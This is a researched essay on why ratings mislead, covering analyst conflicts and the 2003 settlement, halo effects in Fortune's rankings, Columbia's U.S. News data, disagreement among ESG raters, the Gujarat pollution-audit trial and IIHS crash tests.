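Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007), in *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, studied recommendations from January 1996 to June 2003. After adjusting for market movements, they found that independent firms' buy recommendations beat those of investment banks by 0.031 percentage points a day, or almost 8 percentage points a year.

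Most of this gap appeared after the technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked on 10 March 2000. After the peak, the gap averaged 17% a year, and almost 22% for companies that had recently sold shares, according to *Buying stocks?*, a University of Michigan summary of the research.

The banks' hold and sell ratings, however, were more useful than the independent firms'. Shares that banks rated hold or sell did worse than the independent firms' holds and sells by about 4.5 points a year. Barber and colleagues think that banks were reluctant to downgrade companies whose prospects were fading, which would explain both results. Failing companies left on a bank's buy list would make that list perform worse, and the few companies the bank did downgrade would probably be in serious trouble. If the banks' analysts had just been less skilled, their hold and sell ratings should have been less useful too.

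While prices were rising, the banks' reluctance to downgrade stocks did little visible harm, so an investor who checked their record early in 2000 would have found little wrong with it. Credit ratings similarly looked excellent in 2007 when judged by default rates. In UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says*, Barber warned that the study period was short and that the gap between independent firms and banks might not last if the rules changed.

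### Trading commissions and honest enthusiasm

Analysts can have reasons other than underwriting to be optimistic. *Which types of analyst firms are more optimistic?* (Cowen, Groysberg and Healy, 2006) found that analysts at brokers with no underwriting business were more optimistic than those at firms that did underwriting and trading. Analysts at the largest underwriters were especially restrained, possibly because those banks had more reputation to lose. An earlier version of the study covered 4,505 analysts and 5,006 companies from 1998 to 2000, according to The Harbus' *HBS Research Shows Wall Street Settlement Flawed*.

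Cowen and colleagues attribute at least part of analysts' optimism to trading commissions. Large investors tell brokers which analysts' research helped them decide on a trade, and brokers use this feedback to set analysts' pay. A "buy" recommendation can interest anyone with money to invest, while a "sell" mainly interests people who already own the share, because few investors sell short. Agrawal and Chen (2012) also concluded in *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality* that commissions influence analysts' forecasts more than researchers had recognised.

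This does not contradict Barber and colleagues, who measured how the shares performed after analysts gave their opinions, whereas Cowen and colleagues measured how favourable the opinions were. Barber and colleagues found the largest differences after the boom. A broker's analysts could call too many shares a "buy" and still be quicker than a bank's analysts to stop recommending the bad ones.

Another possibility is that the banks' analysts believed what they wrote. When several banks compete to underwrite a company's shares, the company may choose the one whose analyst values it most highly. That analyst will tend to be too optimistic, even without pressure. Analysts may also become attached to their original valuation. Someone who helped sell a share at $18 may sincerely think it a bargain at $14. In Michaely and Womack's sample, about half of the underwriters' recommendations were for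 shares that had fallen more than 20% since the offering.

Michaely and Womack could not fully separate honest enthusiasm from deliberate bias using returns, so they surveyed investment professionals. Of the 26 who replied, 23 thought deliberate bias was the better explanation, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. The poll was small and measured opinion, but the bankers had no obvious reason to choose the answer that made their industry look worse.

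Researchers also disagree about how much harm the bias did. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that analysts with larger conflicts of interest made more favourable recommendations. But share prices moved as if investors had allowed for this, and returns over the following year were unrelated to the size of the conflict. Michaely and Womack may have found more harm because they studied only newly listed companies, about which investors had little other information.

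Institutional investors also seem to have restrained analysts. Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues, in *Conflicts of Interest in Sellside Research*, found that between 1994 and 2000 recommendations tended to be more favourable when there were banking relationships or pressure to generate commissions, and less favourable when institutional investors had a larger presence. Those investors rate the analysts and pay the commissions, so an analyst has more to lose by misleading them.

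### The 2003 settlement

In April 2002 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, released internal Merrill Lynch emails that showed what individual analysts believed, which none of these studies could do. In one, Blodget called the internet company InfoSpace a "piece of junk", although Merrill had been recommending its shares to the public. This was direct evidence of rating inflation, because the published rating was more favorable than the analyst's own opinion.

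In April 2003 ten of the largest Wall Street firms agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle charges that their research was biased. Two more banks joined in 2004. The agreement also required the banks to:

- keep research and investment banking apart, with a chaperone present whenever analysts and bankers communicated
- pay for research from independent firms and give it to their clients
- disclose more about their conflicts of interest.

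The second requirement had a weakness because the settlement treated any firm that did no investment banking as independent. As The Harbus pointed out, banks could therefore meet the requirement with research from brokers, the group that Cowen and colleagues had found to be the most optimistic. The settlement also left out many other banks, although Barber and colleagues found that those banks' buy recommendations had done just as badly.

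Regulators introduced similar industry-wide rules around the same time as the settlement, so researchers usually study their combined effects. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative. Analysts were no longer more likely to be optimistic about their own bank's clients, but they were still reluctant to be negative about those clients. Many firms also replaced five-step rating scales with three-step ones, which makes recommendations from before and after the change harder to compare.

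The share of buy recommendations fell only modestly, from about two-thirds in 2001 to about 59% of recommendations on S&P 500 companies in June 2026, although the 2001 figure covers a wider group of companies. Some of the early decline may have come from the market crash, which would have made analysts more cautious under any rules.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the research and concluded that studies generally linked the settlement and related rules to better recommendations. Twenty years after the settlement, Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* reported on a later study, which found that institutional investors had benefited but retail investors had not done as well.

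### Why the settlement no longer applies

As of 2026, the settlement's special restrictions no longer bind the banks. The SEC agreed on 5 December 2025 to end those that remained, subject to court approval (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). Robert Cook, the head of FINRA, confirms in *Time to Move On* that the court has approved the change.

FINRA's Rule 2241 still applies, and it covers more than 250 other firms. Under the rule, bankers may not supervise analysts, influence their pay or review their draft reports. Analysts may not try to win banking business, and their pay may not depend on contributions to it. Firms must still keep barriers between banking and research, but they can decide when conversations between bankers and analysts need a chaperone.

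Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, criticised the decision in the *Wall Street Journal*. He gave the example of an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who improperly sought business from a company planning to go public in 2014. Cook replied that analysts at several banks bound by the settlement had done the same thing, and that FINRA had punished them all under its own rules. His reply shows that chaperones did not prevent every abuse, though they may still have prevented some. The change is also too recent to know how removing them will affect the banks' research in a boom.

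### Scoring analysts by later returns

Anyone can check how analysts' recommendations turned out, because they are public and dated. But a falling share price does not prove that a "buy" was careless. The analyst may have weighed the evidence well and been unlucky, and a careless analyst may look skilled while a bubble is growing. Comparing hundreds of recommendations, as Michaely and Womack did, averages out much of this luck. Researchers can then detect bias in a group of analysts without knowing which of them were biased.

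It takes many recommendations to distinguish an analyst's skill from luck. Suppose a skilled analyst picks shares that beat the market 60% of the time. Someone who guesses at random has about a 25% chance of doing at least that well over 20 recommendations, and about a 3% chance over 100. The analysts in Hong and Kubik's data averaged only about nine companies a year. These were usually in the same industry, so one piece of industry news could make most of an analyst's recommendations right or wrong at once.

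The result also depends on what the analyst meant by "buy". *Stock Picking, Industry Picking and Market Timing in Sell-Side Research* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2012) points out that brokers define the term against different benchmarks. For example, an internet company's shares might fall 40% in a year when internet shares as a whole fall 60% and the market falls 10%. A "buy" would be correct if it meant that the shares would beat others in the industry, but wrong if it meant that they would beat the market, and an investor who followed it would lose 40% either way. Scoring analysts only against the stock's industry would therefore miss the main error of a hype cycle, overvaluing the whole industry.

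Even the historical record may be unreliable. Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston compared copies, downloaded between 2000 and 2007, of a widely used database of analysts' recommendations. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of matching records had changed from one copy to the next. Some recommendations were different, and some analysts' names had disappeared. The changes were not random, and they affected estimates of how profitable the recommendations had been and whether good analysts stayed good. To score analysts fairly, researchers need a copy of each recommendation saved when the analyst made it.

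## Reputation surveys, prestige lists and governance scores

An analyst's "buy" rating can prove right or wrong within months, but a high ranking in a reputation survey is harder to check because voters are not forecasting anything in particular. Researchers have instead examined what the votes depend on and how companies and executives performed after winning praise. Governance scores are easier to test because the firms that sell them often say what the scores should predict.

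### How *Fortune* compiles its list

The 2026 edition of *Fortune*'s World's Most Admired Companies drew on a pool of 685 companies, according to Advisory Board's *Fortune* (2026). Korn Ferry, which runs the survey, selects up to ten top executives and seven outside directors from each listed company, plus industry analysts. Companies can edit their own lists of participants before the survey goes out. *Apple tops the 2026 World's Most Admired Companies list* (Heimer and DeCarlo, 2026) explains that these insiders then score their own businesses and their immediate competitors.

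Respondents mark each company from 0 (poor) to 10 (excellent) on nine attributes: talent, management, social responsibility, innovativeness, products, use of assets, financial soundness, long-term investment value, and effectiveness in doing business globally. The form lists the attributes without defining them. Respondents may answer from first-hand knowledge or from "anything you may have observed or heard". Korn Ferry averages the nine marks, and the top half of each industry counts as "most admired", even if respondents overrate the industry as a whole.

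The better-known All-Star list, the overall top 50, comes from a separate vote. Each respondent picks the ten companies they admire most, in any industry, from a ballot limited to companies that did well in the previous year's survey. A newly fashionable company therefore has to wait to get on the ballot, which gives some protection against sudden enthusiasm. But the rule also keeps declining companies on the ballot. The retailer Target ranked 27th in 2025 and dropped out of the top 50 only in 2026, when its shares were more than 60% below their 2021 peak.

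Letting executives grade their rivals may not be the survey's main weakness. *Under Construction*, by Bermiss, Zajac and King, cites earlier research in which the executives' scores and the analysts' scores had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Analysts have no employer on the list to promote. The high correlation is still weak evidence that the scores are right, because both groups may have been looking at the same financial results.

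### Measuring the halo effect

The same companies tend to score well on many different attributes. *Here's How a Company Can Become One of the World's Most Admired* (Tkaczyk, 2016) lists that year's top ten for each of the nine attributes. Five companies (Disney, Apple, Starbucks, Nike and Alphabet) took 39 of the 90 places, and Disney appeared in all nine lists. Wells Fargo came tenth for quality of management. Seven months later, regulators fined the bank because its staff had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission.

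Good companies may really do many things well, so overlap alone does not prove a halo effect. In 1994 Fryxell and Wang examined the overlap with factor analysis, a method for finding hidden influences that could explain why answers to different questions rise and fall together. The survey then rated companies on eight attributes. If respondents judged them separately, the analysis should find several factors, perhaps one for finances and another for social responsibility. *Managerial Cognition and Reputation* (Tracey, Kabanoff and Newton, 2011) reports that Fryxell and Wang found the eight attributes behaved like a single factor, which mostly represented financial performance.

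*Removing the Financial Performance Halo from Fortune's Most Admired Companies* (Brown and Perry, 1994) found that past financial performance explained about 55% of the variation in companies' overall scores in the 1991 survey. Some of that link is legitimate, because the eight attributes included financial soundness, use of assets and investment value, which good results ought to raise. The halo effect is the part that spills over into attributes such as social responsibility, for which profits are weak evidence.

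Brown and Perry also proposed a way to remove the effect. A researcher uses respondents' scores for other companies to predict a company's score from its financial results, then subtracts the predicted score from the actual one. Suppose a very profitable company scores 7.8 against a predicted 7.5, and a less profitable one scores 6.4 against a predicted 5.6. Their adjusted scores are +0.3 and +0.8, so the company with the lower published score now ranks higher.

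The method probably removes too much. Good management tends to produce good results, so subtracting everything that profits can predict also removes some real knowledge about management. The adjusted score works best for questions where profits should be irrelevant.

Reputation does seem to contain information beyond past financial performance. Tracey and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Roberts and Dowling in which past financial performance explained only about 15% of the variation in relative reputation, and the rest helped predict whether a company would keep earning above-average profits. However, a study of 77 Australian companies found no effect in either direction between reputation and financial performance.

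The halo may also have weakened. *Re-Assessing the Relationship between the Fortune Reputation Data and Financial Performance* (Flanagan, O'Shaughnessy and Palmer, 2011) repeated the analysis with later surveys. It found a far weaker link between financial performance and overall scores than Brown and Perry had, and it found that allowing for differences between industries was important. The 55% figure comes from one survey in one year, so it would be a mistake to apply it to *Fortune*'s list today.

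A halo also changes how people describe a company after its performance declines. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, gives the example of the computer maker Dell, which topped *Fortune*'s list in February 2005. Two years later, with performance slumping, Dell replaced its chief executive. Observers who had admired its business model now criticised Dell's faith in it. *Business Week* blamed complacency and a belief that the model would always keep the company ahead.

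### How the press changes what counts as success

A weaker link to profits does not necessarily mean that respondents have become more careful. They may have started to admire a different number.

Bermiss and colleagues tested this with *Fortune*'s scores from 1993 to 2006, using 3,372 yearly observations of companies. They also tracked how often, and how favourably, *Fortune* and *Forbes* wrote about particular financial measures. Companies with more free cash flow (roughly, the cash left after running costs and investments) received higher reputation scores when the press gave that measure more favourable attention. Extra coverage of revenue and net income, which were already widely known, had no such effect.

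The dot-com boom is an extreme example. Many young companies ran at a loss to gain customers quickly, and venture capitalists and stock analysts came to believe that net income no longer mattered much. Bermiss and colleagues note that many of these companies climbed the reputation rankings despite low earnings.

In a hype cycle, respondents may be influenced both by good results and by a new idea of which results are good. Brown and Perry's adjustment would not fully solve this problem, because subtracting the effect of profits from dot-com companies' scores would have left any halo from fast growth.

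### Whether admired companies are good investments

Long-term investment value is one of the nine attributes, so share returns are a fair test of that part of the survey. In a paper published in 2010, Deniz Anginer and Meir Statman compared admired companies, which had high *Fortune* scores, with "spurned" companies, which had low ones, re-sorting the companies every year. LeCompte's *Unadmired Stocks Beat Admired Ones?* reports that from April 1983 to March 2007 the spurned companies returned an average of 18.3% a year and the admired ones 16.3%. Increases in admiration also tended to come before lower returns, according to Santa Clara University's *Investing in Admired Companies*.

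The admired companies' shares may have done worse because they were too expensive, not because the companies were badly run. CNNMoney's *Are good companies bad investments?* (2007) adds that the admired companies were much larger, and that small, cheaply valued companies have often done better over long periods. A few very large gains, such as AOL's in 1998, also raised the spurned group's average, while many of the others struggled. Someone who bought only two or three of the group could easily have missed the winners.

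Anderson and Smith, however, reported in 2006 that *Fortune*'s ten most admired companies had returned 17.7% a year, compared with 13.0% for the S&P 500. CXO Advisory points out that the comparison is uneven, because the study weighted the admired companies equally, while the index gives more weight to larger companies. Both findings could also be true, since admired companies could have beaten the index while spurned companies did better still.

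That would not settle the whole disagreement, because some earlier studies found that high-ranked companies did better than low-ranked ones. CSInvesting's *Stock Returns Of Admired Companies And Spurned Ones* reprints a list that includes these studies from Anginer and Statman's paper. The results seem to depend on the years, the weighting and the companies chosen, so an investor has little reason to treat a high ranking as a recommendation or a warning.

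### Chief executives after they win awards

Business magazines also give awards to individual chief executives, whose companies often do worse afterwards. Much of this decline is probably regression to the mean. Awards usually follow unusually good results, which usually involve some luck. Because luck does not reliably continue, later results will on average be closer to normal even if the award has no effect.

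Suppose half of the variation in companies' yearly performance comes from lasting differences between them and half from luck. A company that beats the average by 20 percentage points this year should, on average, beat it by only 10 next year. A magazine that honours the best performers every year will therefore seem to harm them, because their lead will tend to shrink even if the honour has no effect.

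In *Superstar CEOs* (2009), Malmendier and Tate tried to separate this effect from any harm done by the award itself. They compiled awards that the business press and other organisations gave to American chief executives between 1975 and 2002. They estimated each executive's chance of winning from the characteristics of the executive and the company, then matched each winner with the non-winner whose estimated chance was closest at the time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Superstar CEOs*, 2009). The two executives in each pair should have benefited about equally from luck that would not last.

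The made-up figures below show how the comparison works. They are returns compared with the market.

| | Before the award | After the award | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | +30% | –5% | –35 points |
| Matched non-winners | +30% | +10% | –20 points |

In this example, regression to the mean accounts for 20 points of the winners' decline, and the award may have caused the remaining 15.

In the real data, winners did worse than their matched controls by 12% to 20%, according to the summary quoted on the blog Club Troppo (2011). Malmendier and Tate also found that after the award, winners were paid more and spent more time sitting on other companies' boards and writing books. The effects were strongest in companies with weak governance. This suggests that the award gave some executives more power over their boards, or more distractions.

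The matching can use only characteristics that appear in the data, while the people who chose the winners also saw press coverage and sensed the public mood. If they tended to choose executives whose companies investors were most overexcited about, those companies' shares would have underperformed later even if the award did no harm. But that overexcitement would not explain why winners took on more outside work.

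If Malmendier and Tate are right, a magazine's accurate praise can become less accurate partly because the magazine printed it. Rating triggers create the reverse risk, in which a downgrade makes a company weaker.

### Universities that supply their own figures

Organisations also change what they do, or what they report, to rank higher. University rankings are a good example because the publisher announces its criteria and the universities supply many of the figures.

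Bermiss and colleagues cite research showing that when a law school falls even slightly below the top 50 in the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, the quality of its future applicants declines significantly. The pressure to rank well can also produce real improvements, and they cite evidence that companies with poor ratings for social and environmental conduct changed their behaviour to earn better ones.

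Some changes improve the number without improving anything else. For example, *U.S. News* used the share of classes with fewer than 20 students. A department that teaches 200 students in ten classes of 20 scores zero. If it splits them into nine classes of 19 and one of 29, it scores 90%, even though the average class still has 20 students and those in the largest class are worse off.

After Columbia University reached second place in the *U.S. News* national ranking, one of its own mathematics professors found that it had submitted incorrect figures. *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (Thaddeus, 2022) compared them with other records, including figures reported to the US Department of Education. Columbia had said that 96.5% of its non-medical faculty worked full-time, but the government figures implied about 74.1%. It had also reported 6 students per faculty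 member, but Thaddeus calculated that the number should have been between 8 and 11 under *U.S. News*'s own rules.

Columbia's provost, Mary Boyce, announced a review and said the university would not submit data that year. In September 2022 she acknowledged that Columbia had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and for the share of faculty with the highest degree in their field, according to *I Love the Upper West Side*. *U.S. News* ranked Columbia 18th that month.

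Former students sued Columbia, saying the false data had led them to enrol and to pay too much. One of the disputed claims was that 83% of classes had fewer than 20 students. Columbia agreed in 2025 to pay $9 million in a settlement covering about 22,000 students, Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported. If all of them claimed a share, each would receive about $273 after likely legal fees, according to TaxProf Blog (2025). Columbia said it deeply regretted deficiencies in its reporting.

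One professor found the discrepancies by comparing records, which shows how little checking the ranking involved. The discrepancies don't show that anyone at Columbia set out to deceive *U.S. News*. Columbia's teaching can hardly have worsened enough within a year to explain a fall of 16 places, so much of the change must have come from the data. Thaddeus thought the new rank was no more meaningful than the old one.

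### Governance scores and later trouble

Governance scores, like most safety scorecards for AI developers, are based mainly on documents. Documents can show how many directors are independent, but they seldom show whether those directors challenge the chief executive or, as with FTX, whether the board meets at all.

A policy can still be worth recording if companies that have it get into less trouble. In *Rating the ratings*, Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010) tested whether governance scores could predict such trouble. A 2008 working paper version of the study covered four rating firms: RiskMetrics, GovernanceMetrics International, The Corporate Library and Audit Integrity. The researchers said these firms had made bold claims about predicting companies' future performance and problems such as shareholder lawsuits.

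The working paper used more than 15,000 ratings of 6,827 companies from late 2005 to early 2007, according to Stanford GSB's *How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings?*. The researchers compared them with five later outcomes:

- whether the company had to correct its published accounts
- whether shareholders sued it
- its return on assets
- its market value compared with the value of its assets
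- the return on its shares, adjusted for risk.

They found only a weak link between the scores and later outcomes. Where the scores predicted anything, the effect was too small to support the raters' claims. The published paper concluded that the scores did not give shareholders useful information.

Earlier studies had been more favourable, but many of them compared scores with results that companies had already achieved. A score would then look accurate even if the rater had just given good marks to successful companies. Daines and colleagues avoided this problem by using only outcomes that came after the ratings, as any test for a halo effect must.

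The study tracked outcomes only through 2007, according to IR Impact's *Rating the ratings* (2008), so it ended before the financial crisis put companies' boards under strain. Lawsuits and share returns also have many causes besides governance, which makes a weak effect hard to detect. The results therefore do not show that governance is unimportant. David Larcker, one of the researchers, thought everyone would agree that good governance was valuable, but he doubted the method, asking, "can you measure it without even talking to the companies being rated?"

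### Why sustainability raters disagree

ESG ratings also grade companies on governance, along with their environmental and social records. Several large firms sell these ratings, and the firms often rate the same company differently.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their scores. An earlier draft, based on five raters, found 0.61, as MIT Sloan reported. Credit ratings from Moody's and S&P have a correlation of 0.92 or higher, depending on the version of the study.

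They traced the disagreement to three sources. Raters differ in scope when one includes a topic, such as lobbying, that another leaves out. They differ in measurement when they assess the same topic with different evidence; one might judge a company's treatment of its workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue. Raters can also give the topics different weights in the total. An example with a made-up company shows how the three combine, with weights in brackets.

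| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 80 (50%) | 80 (30%) |
| Treatment of workers | 70 (50%) | 40 (50%) |
| Lobbying | Not included | 20 (20%) |
| Overall score | 75 | 48 |

The gap is 27 points. If Rater B had measured the treatment of workers as Rater A did, its total would rise by 15 points, to 63. Dropping lobbying, and sharing its weight between the other two topics in proportion, would add nearly 11 more. Using the same weights as Rater A would close the last point or so. (Making the changes in a different order would divide the gap somewhat differently.)

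Among the real raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. Readers can correct for differences in scope and weights more easily than for differences in measurement. An investor who does not care about lobbying can ignore that score, and anyone with the topic scores can choose new weights. But if two raters reach opposite conclusions about how the same company treats its workers, readers cannot find out which one is right by changing the weights.

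Part of the measurement problem was another halo effect. Berg and colleagues found that a rater's overall view of a company influenced the company's scores on individual topics. A company that did well with a rater on some topics tended to do well with the same rater on others. Professional analysts with detailed lists of indicators therefore let a general impression affect specific marks, as executives do when they fill in *Fortune*'s survey.

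### More disclosure, more disagreement

Requiring companies to disclose more may not make raters agree. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Companies that disclose a lot could be more complicated, so they also followed the same companies over time and examined what happened when disclosure became compulsory. Disagreement rose in those tests as well.

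A possible explanation is that raters have little to interpret when a company discloses nothing. If it publishes no figures on workplace injuries, several raters may make a similar assumption about it. If it reports 40 injuries, down from 60 the year before, one rater may see a poor record and another an improvement. A third may suspect that a rival with lower figures is failing to record some of its injuries.

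Raters also disagreed more about outcomes than about policies. They can easily agree on whether a company has a safety policy, but it is much harder to agree on whether its workplaces are safe. Serafeim writes in *ESG* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that most sustainability measures have recorded what companies do, such as adopting a policy, rather than the results. Raters could therefore agree more by grading only policies, but their scores would then omit the results that most readers care about.

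### When agreement is a good sign

For ordinary company bonds, the high correlation between credit ratings is probably an advantage over sustainability ratings. The credit rating agencies are all trying to predict much the same event, and decades of defaults show that their ratings put companies in roughly the right order. Sustainability ratings have no such test, and Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, expects disagreement among them to persist because there is no single outcome to measure.

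But close agreement did not protect investors in mortgage securities, most of which had at least two credit ratings. The value of agreement depends on why the raters agree. Suppose six raters measure the same quality, make unrelated errors, and have scores with an average correlation of 0.54 with one another. Each rater's scores would then have a correlation of about 0.73 with the truth. The average of all six would reach about 0.94, so a reader who combined the scores would lose little from the raters' disagreement.

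Now suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.92 because both raters rely on the same mistaken assumption about house prices. Each rater's scores could have a correlation with the truth as low as 0.5, and averaging them would hardly help. A reader who sees only the scores would trust the wrong group.

The example with six raters makes sustainability ratings look more reliable than they are, because real ratings do not all measure the same quality and may share some errors. Still, disagreement does not make them worthless. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) treat each score as a mixture of signal and noise and conclude that there is a signal, especially in the relationship between the scores and share returns. They oppose forcing raters to use one standard method, because that would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and remove the incentive to improve it.

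Berg supports standardized disclosure by companies. Christensen and colleagues' results suggest that it would not reduce disagreement among raters much. But if all raters had the same facts and published their scores for each topic and the evidence behind them, readers could tell whether raters disagreed because of their judgment or their information.

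## Experiments, product tests and the features that protect a rating

Studies of existing raters seldom compare raters that differ in only one way. Egan-Jones and Moody's, for example, differed in more than who paid them. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning raters to different rules. One such experiment took place in India, among auditors who measure factory pollution. The auditors had much the same conflict of interest as an issuer-paid rating agency, because the factories chose and paid them.

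### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to file a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. The safeguards looked strict because audit teams needed qualified staff, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports.

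But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided plants around Gujarat's two largest cities into two groups. The final sample had 473 plants, most of them textile factories. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 had a new one, which made four changes:

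- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

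Repeating one reading in five deters falsification more than the fraction may suggest. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and the engineers choose which to repeat independently, they have about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the ten.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. The table gives approximate shares based on Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

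| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of plants emitted between 75% and 100% of the limit for suspended particles, a dangerous air pollutant. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors seem to have made up numbers that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. Some still did so under the new system, where auditors put 39% of plants in that range and the engineers found 14%.

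Plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming and could have run cleaner that day. This might explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so the new system did not just attract more honest auditors.

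The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for exceeding a limit by less than half, but did so in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit. The size of the average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

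They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from less pollution.

### What the trial could not separate

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they argue that some would do little alone. Without repeat visits, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep getting business despite the visits. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

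The timing of the results suggests that paying auditors for accuracy made them more truthful. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other group, when accuracy pay began. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because something else could have changed at the same time.

Gujarat then adopted only part of the package. In 2015 the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state. As of 2019, its own officials were still reviewing the auditors' reports and nobody was repeating readings on site, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The trial's results may therefore overstate what the statewide policy achieves.

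India issued national environmental audit rules on 29 August 2025, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* reports. The rules assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system still needs repeat audits by regulators, and pooled fees so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

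A pollution reading is also much easier to check than a credit rating. An engineer can repeat the reading within days, but a default may take years to happen and can happen to a company that deserved its rating. The trial is therefore strong evidence about how to stop raters from misreporting facts, but weaker evidence about how to improve forecasts.

### Paid raters in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments lose realism but let researchers set every payment. In *An experimental investigation of rating-market regulation*, Keser, Özgümüs and colleagues (2017) had 86 participants play 20 rounds of a game in pairs, with one player issuing a product and the other rating it. In each round the product was equally likely to be good or bad, and only the rater could find out which before rating it. The issuer earned 95 points without a rating, 160 with a good rating and 20 with a bad one.

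The rater earned 100 points for an honest rating, less for a false one, and only 10 if the issuer did not ask for a rating. Its fee did not depend on the verdict, and every rating became public. The game thus combined Cuomo's 2008 reform with the compulsory publication that Bolton and colleagues had recommended.

With an honest rater, an issuer would earn an average of 90 points, less than the 95 it could earn without a rating. An issuer that expected honesty should therefore never have asked for a rating, but the results were very different.

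| | Low penalty | High penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of participants | 21 | 22 |
| Points the rater lost for a false rating | 10 | 50 |
| Rounds in which the issuer asked for a rating | 79% | 71% |
| Bad products that received a good rating, when the issuer asked | 57% | 46% |

Raters were protecting future business. They lost at most 50 points for a false rating, but 90 for each round without the issuer's business. Issuers were more likely to return after a rater had called a bad product good. In the last round, when raters had no future business to lose, false ratings fell sharply. The higher penalty had no statistically clear effect overall.

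The participants were students, and nobody in the game lost money by trusting a false rating. Real raters also have more than one client, so losing one may matter less to them. But the experiment shows that raters can inflate ratings even when the issuer pays in advance and cannot hide the result, as long as the issuer can choose whether to hire the same rater again.

In *Rating Agencies – An Experimental Analysis of Their Remuneration Model*, Bühren and Pleßner (2019) found that raters gave similar assessments whether issuers, investors or the experimenter paid them. This does not necessarily contradict Keser and colleagues, who never varied who paid. The raters in Keser's study responded to the prospect of repeat business, so an issuer's power to choose its rater may matter more than the payment itself.

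### A new crash test

A car's crash rating depends on a physical test, so enthusiasm for a brand cannot easily affect the result. But manufacturers can still learn what the test measures and neglect everything else.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its older frontal test, 40% of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. Most models had come to earn a good rating, so the test did little to distinguish them, yet people were still dying in cars rated good. A 2009 IIHS study of such cars, described in Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings*, found that nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats were "small overlap" crashes, in which only a corner of the car hits something.

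IIHS therefore added a test in which just 25% of the car's width hits a rigid barrier, missing most of the structure designed to absorb a frontal crash. In August 2012 it published results for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor, according to Insurance Journal (2012). The poor group included the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4, so an expensive brand did not guarantee protection in this kind of crash.

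Manufacturers responded quickly. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). But IIHS had tested only the driver's side. When it repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, only one would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

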